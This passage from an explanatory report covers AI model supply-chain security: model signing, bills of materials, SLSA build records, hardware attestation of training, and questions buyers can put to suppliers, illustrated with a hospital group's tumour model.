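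NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. If an insider altered the weights after training but before signing, the altered version would get a genuine NVIDIA signature. The Coalition recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Anyone with both manifests could then check whether a file had changed in between.

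A signature also stops matching when someone makes a legitimate change to a model. If the hospital group converts a pickle file to Safetensors, the new file has a different hash, so the group should check the publisher's signature before the conversion and sign the new file itself.

On public hubs, people other than the original publisher often modify models. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied quantized models, which are copies with rounded weights that fit on smaller computers. The publisher signs the full weights, but many users run a quantized copy made by a stranger. The stranger can sign that copy too, but the signature doesn't show that it was made faithfully from the original.

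Users could check whether a stranger's compressed model came from the original weights by repeating the compression and comparing hashes, if they knew exactly how the stranger had done it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. For up to 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available. None had a full record of the software build that produced the file, including the compiler and its settings.

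These details matter because different computers can round numbers slightly differently. Using the information on the model pages, Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one of eight compressed files from four Qwen models. After adding two missing details, the precision used for each table of weights and one compiler setting, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers. Publishers could therefore make many of these compressed files checkable by recording those two details.

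### Bills of materials and build records

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as datasets, earlier models, software and licences. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a team can search these lists to find the models that used it.

A build record covers the process as well as the ingredients. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google adapts such records from ordinary software. These records follow a framework called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record lists the system that built the product, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies. The table shows how the documents would differ for the hospital group's tumour model.

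| Document | What it would contain | A question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The hashes of the released files and the group's identity | Is this the model that the group released? |
| Bill of materials | The outside image model, the university's licensed scans, the group's own scans and the version of PyTorch | Does the model depend on a dataset that someone has just reported as poisoned? |
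| Build record | The hashes of the training program and each dataset, the settings, and the system that ran the job | Did the group train the model with the code it had reviewed? |

A build record is only as trustworthy as the system that writes it. If the training program writes its own record, an attacker who controls the program can also falsify the record. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes SLSA as a scale that runs from a basic record at Level 1 to sealed-off builds with two-person review at Level 4. A research group that changes its training code several times a day would find Level 4 very hard to maintain.

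A more basic problem with bills of materials is that publishers leave out much of the information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an OWASP tool to generate bills for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool gave the bills an average completeness score of 54 out of 100, and none scored above 69. About 73% of the bills named a licence, but only 39% named any dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

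The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including the model's intended use and information about its training, were empty in all 97,940 bills. At least some publishers had probably written about intended use, so the tool may have failed to find it. Better software could fix that, but it can't recover the name of a dataset that the publisher never disclosed.

A bill of materials that names a dataset may still omit that dataset's sources. If a bill for Olmo 3 listed Proof-Pile-2 but not RedPajama, where Proof-Pile-2 got its papers, a search for RedPajama would find nothing. Each dataset therefore needs its own bill. A dishonest supplier can also omit or invent a dataset, and a signature on the bill only shows who made the false claim.

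### How hardware could confirm the training

A TEE could make a build record harder to falsify. Suppose the hospital group wants to show another hospital how it trained the tumour model without handing over patients' scans. It could do so as follows:

1. The TEE starts the training program, and the hardware records the program's hash.
2. The program hashes the scans, the starting model and the settings as it loads them.
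3. When training ends, the program hashes the finished weights and adds this hash to the record.
4. The TEE puts a hash of the whole record into an attestation report, which the hardware signs.
5. The other hospital checks the report, then compares the weights it received with the hash in the record.

The other hospital then has evidence that this program produced these weights from data with these hashes. Someone it trusts still has to read the program, because a program that hashed one set of scans and trained on another would produce a convincing but false record.

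Repeating the training would be a more direct check, but the other hospital would need the scans. Even with them, it probably wouldn't get identical weights. Liu and Tsai recalculated the calibration data for one small model using the same text and software version. The typical value differed from the published one by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tables in the compressed model. A month of training involves far more arithmetic, so small differences would have many more chances to build up.

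The record would show which data the group used, but that data could still be poisoned. An attacker with a stolen signing key, like the one the TEE.fail team extracted, could forge the whole report. Training would also be slower, as Asad and Grunseid measured.

The tools for this are new. Erfan and colleagues list several research systems. AICert ties the training settings, dataset hashes and finished model to a hardware-backed proof, Laminator uses attestation to support claims about a model's properties, and Atlas combines TEEs with a public log. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials during training. No major developer appears to have released a large model with an attested record of its full training run. For now, the method seems best suited to a job like the hospital group's, which fits on one protected machine.

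### Who signs and who checks

Few publishers used an earlier signing method, which involved signing individual edits with a system called GPG. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed edits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. Chaudhuri and colleagues thought people avoided the method because managing the keys was laborious and error-prone, and because signing slowed uploads.

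The newer format has some large adopters. NVIDIA says it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Its NVIDIA AI Enterprise security documentation says only that the company has started signing models in the catalogue and eventually aims to cover them all. Both statements could be true if the second includes models from other publishers. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting it too.

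IBM signs its Granite language models with a Sigstore identity, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses. Sigstore's own tool still carried an "alpha" label in October 2025, which normally marks early software. There seems to be no recent count of signed public models to compare with the 2023 figure, so it is unclear whether the new format has changed much.

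A signature helps only if somebody checks it, and this is where adoption looks weakest. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that some producers do sign, but that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the process for NIM, the company's packaged software for running models. NIM automatically checks the downloaded files for errors but doesn't check the signature. To verify the signature, a user installs two tools, finds a 64-character identifier, looks up the matching version, downloads the model, signature and certificate separately, and runs the check.

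An engineer in a hurry may well skip the verification procedure. The procedure also gets the certificate from NVIDIA's servers, so an attacker who controlled them might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who keeps a copy of the certificate from an earlier download would notice the change.

Automating model checks is better than asking people to be more careful. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a program that checks a model before the software that needs it starts, and Red Hat distributes a version. The program covers only jobs that an administrator has labelled for checking, so if someone forgets the label, the model goes unchecked. The hospital group could build the check into the program that moves files into its training area, which would block unsigned or altered models without anyone having to remember the check.

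### Questions for suppliers and the risk of saying too much

The Australian government and agencies in seven other countries advise organisations that buy AI systems to require bills of materials for both the AI and its ordinary software. They suggest asking where the training data came from, how the supplier knows that nobody has tampered with the data or the model, and how the supplier checks that a saved model is safe to open. They also advise buyers to find out who can access their data, and to use contracts that cover security and require suppliers to report incidents when they discover them.

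A supplier could answer most of these questions with a page of reassuring prose. The hospital group would learn more by asking for things it can check:

- the names and hashes of the datasets, including those inside other datasets
- the identity that signs the model, and the stage at which it signs
- the build record for the exact version on sale
- the name of anyone who converted or compressed the model after training

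Some suppliers will refuse to share a full build record, sometimes for legitimate reasons. The record is the kind of technical documentation that Linwei Ding copied from Google, and it could save a competitor months of experiments. It could also help an attacker, who could use the exact software versions to find known flaws to try and the list of web sources to find expired domain names that might be worth buying.

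Replacing names with hashes does little to hide public datasets, because anyone can download one, compute its hash and look for a match in the record. Hashes give better protection to private data such as the hospital group's scans, because outsiders don't have the files to compare.

The supplier could instead publish the signature and a short bill of materials, and keep the full record private. If it also publishes a hash of the full record when it releases the model, a customer or auditor who later sees the record can confirm that the supplier hasn't changed it since. This protects the recipe fairly well, but customers can no longer search for a poisoned dataset themselves. The contract should therefore set a deadline, perhaps two working days, for the supplier to search its records and answer, because the hospital group won't know whether to keep using the model until the supplier answers.
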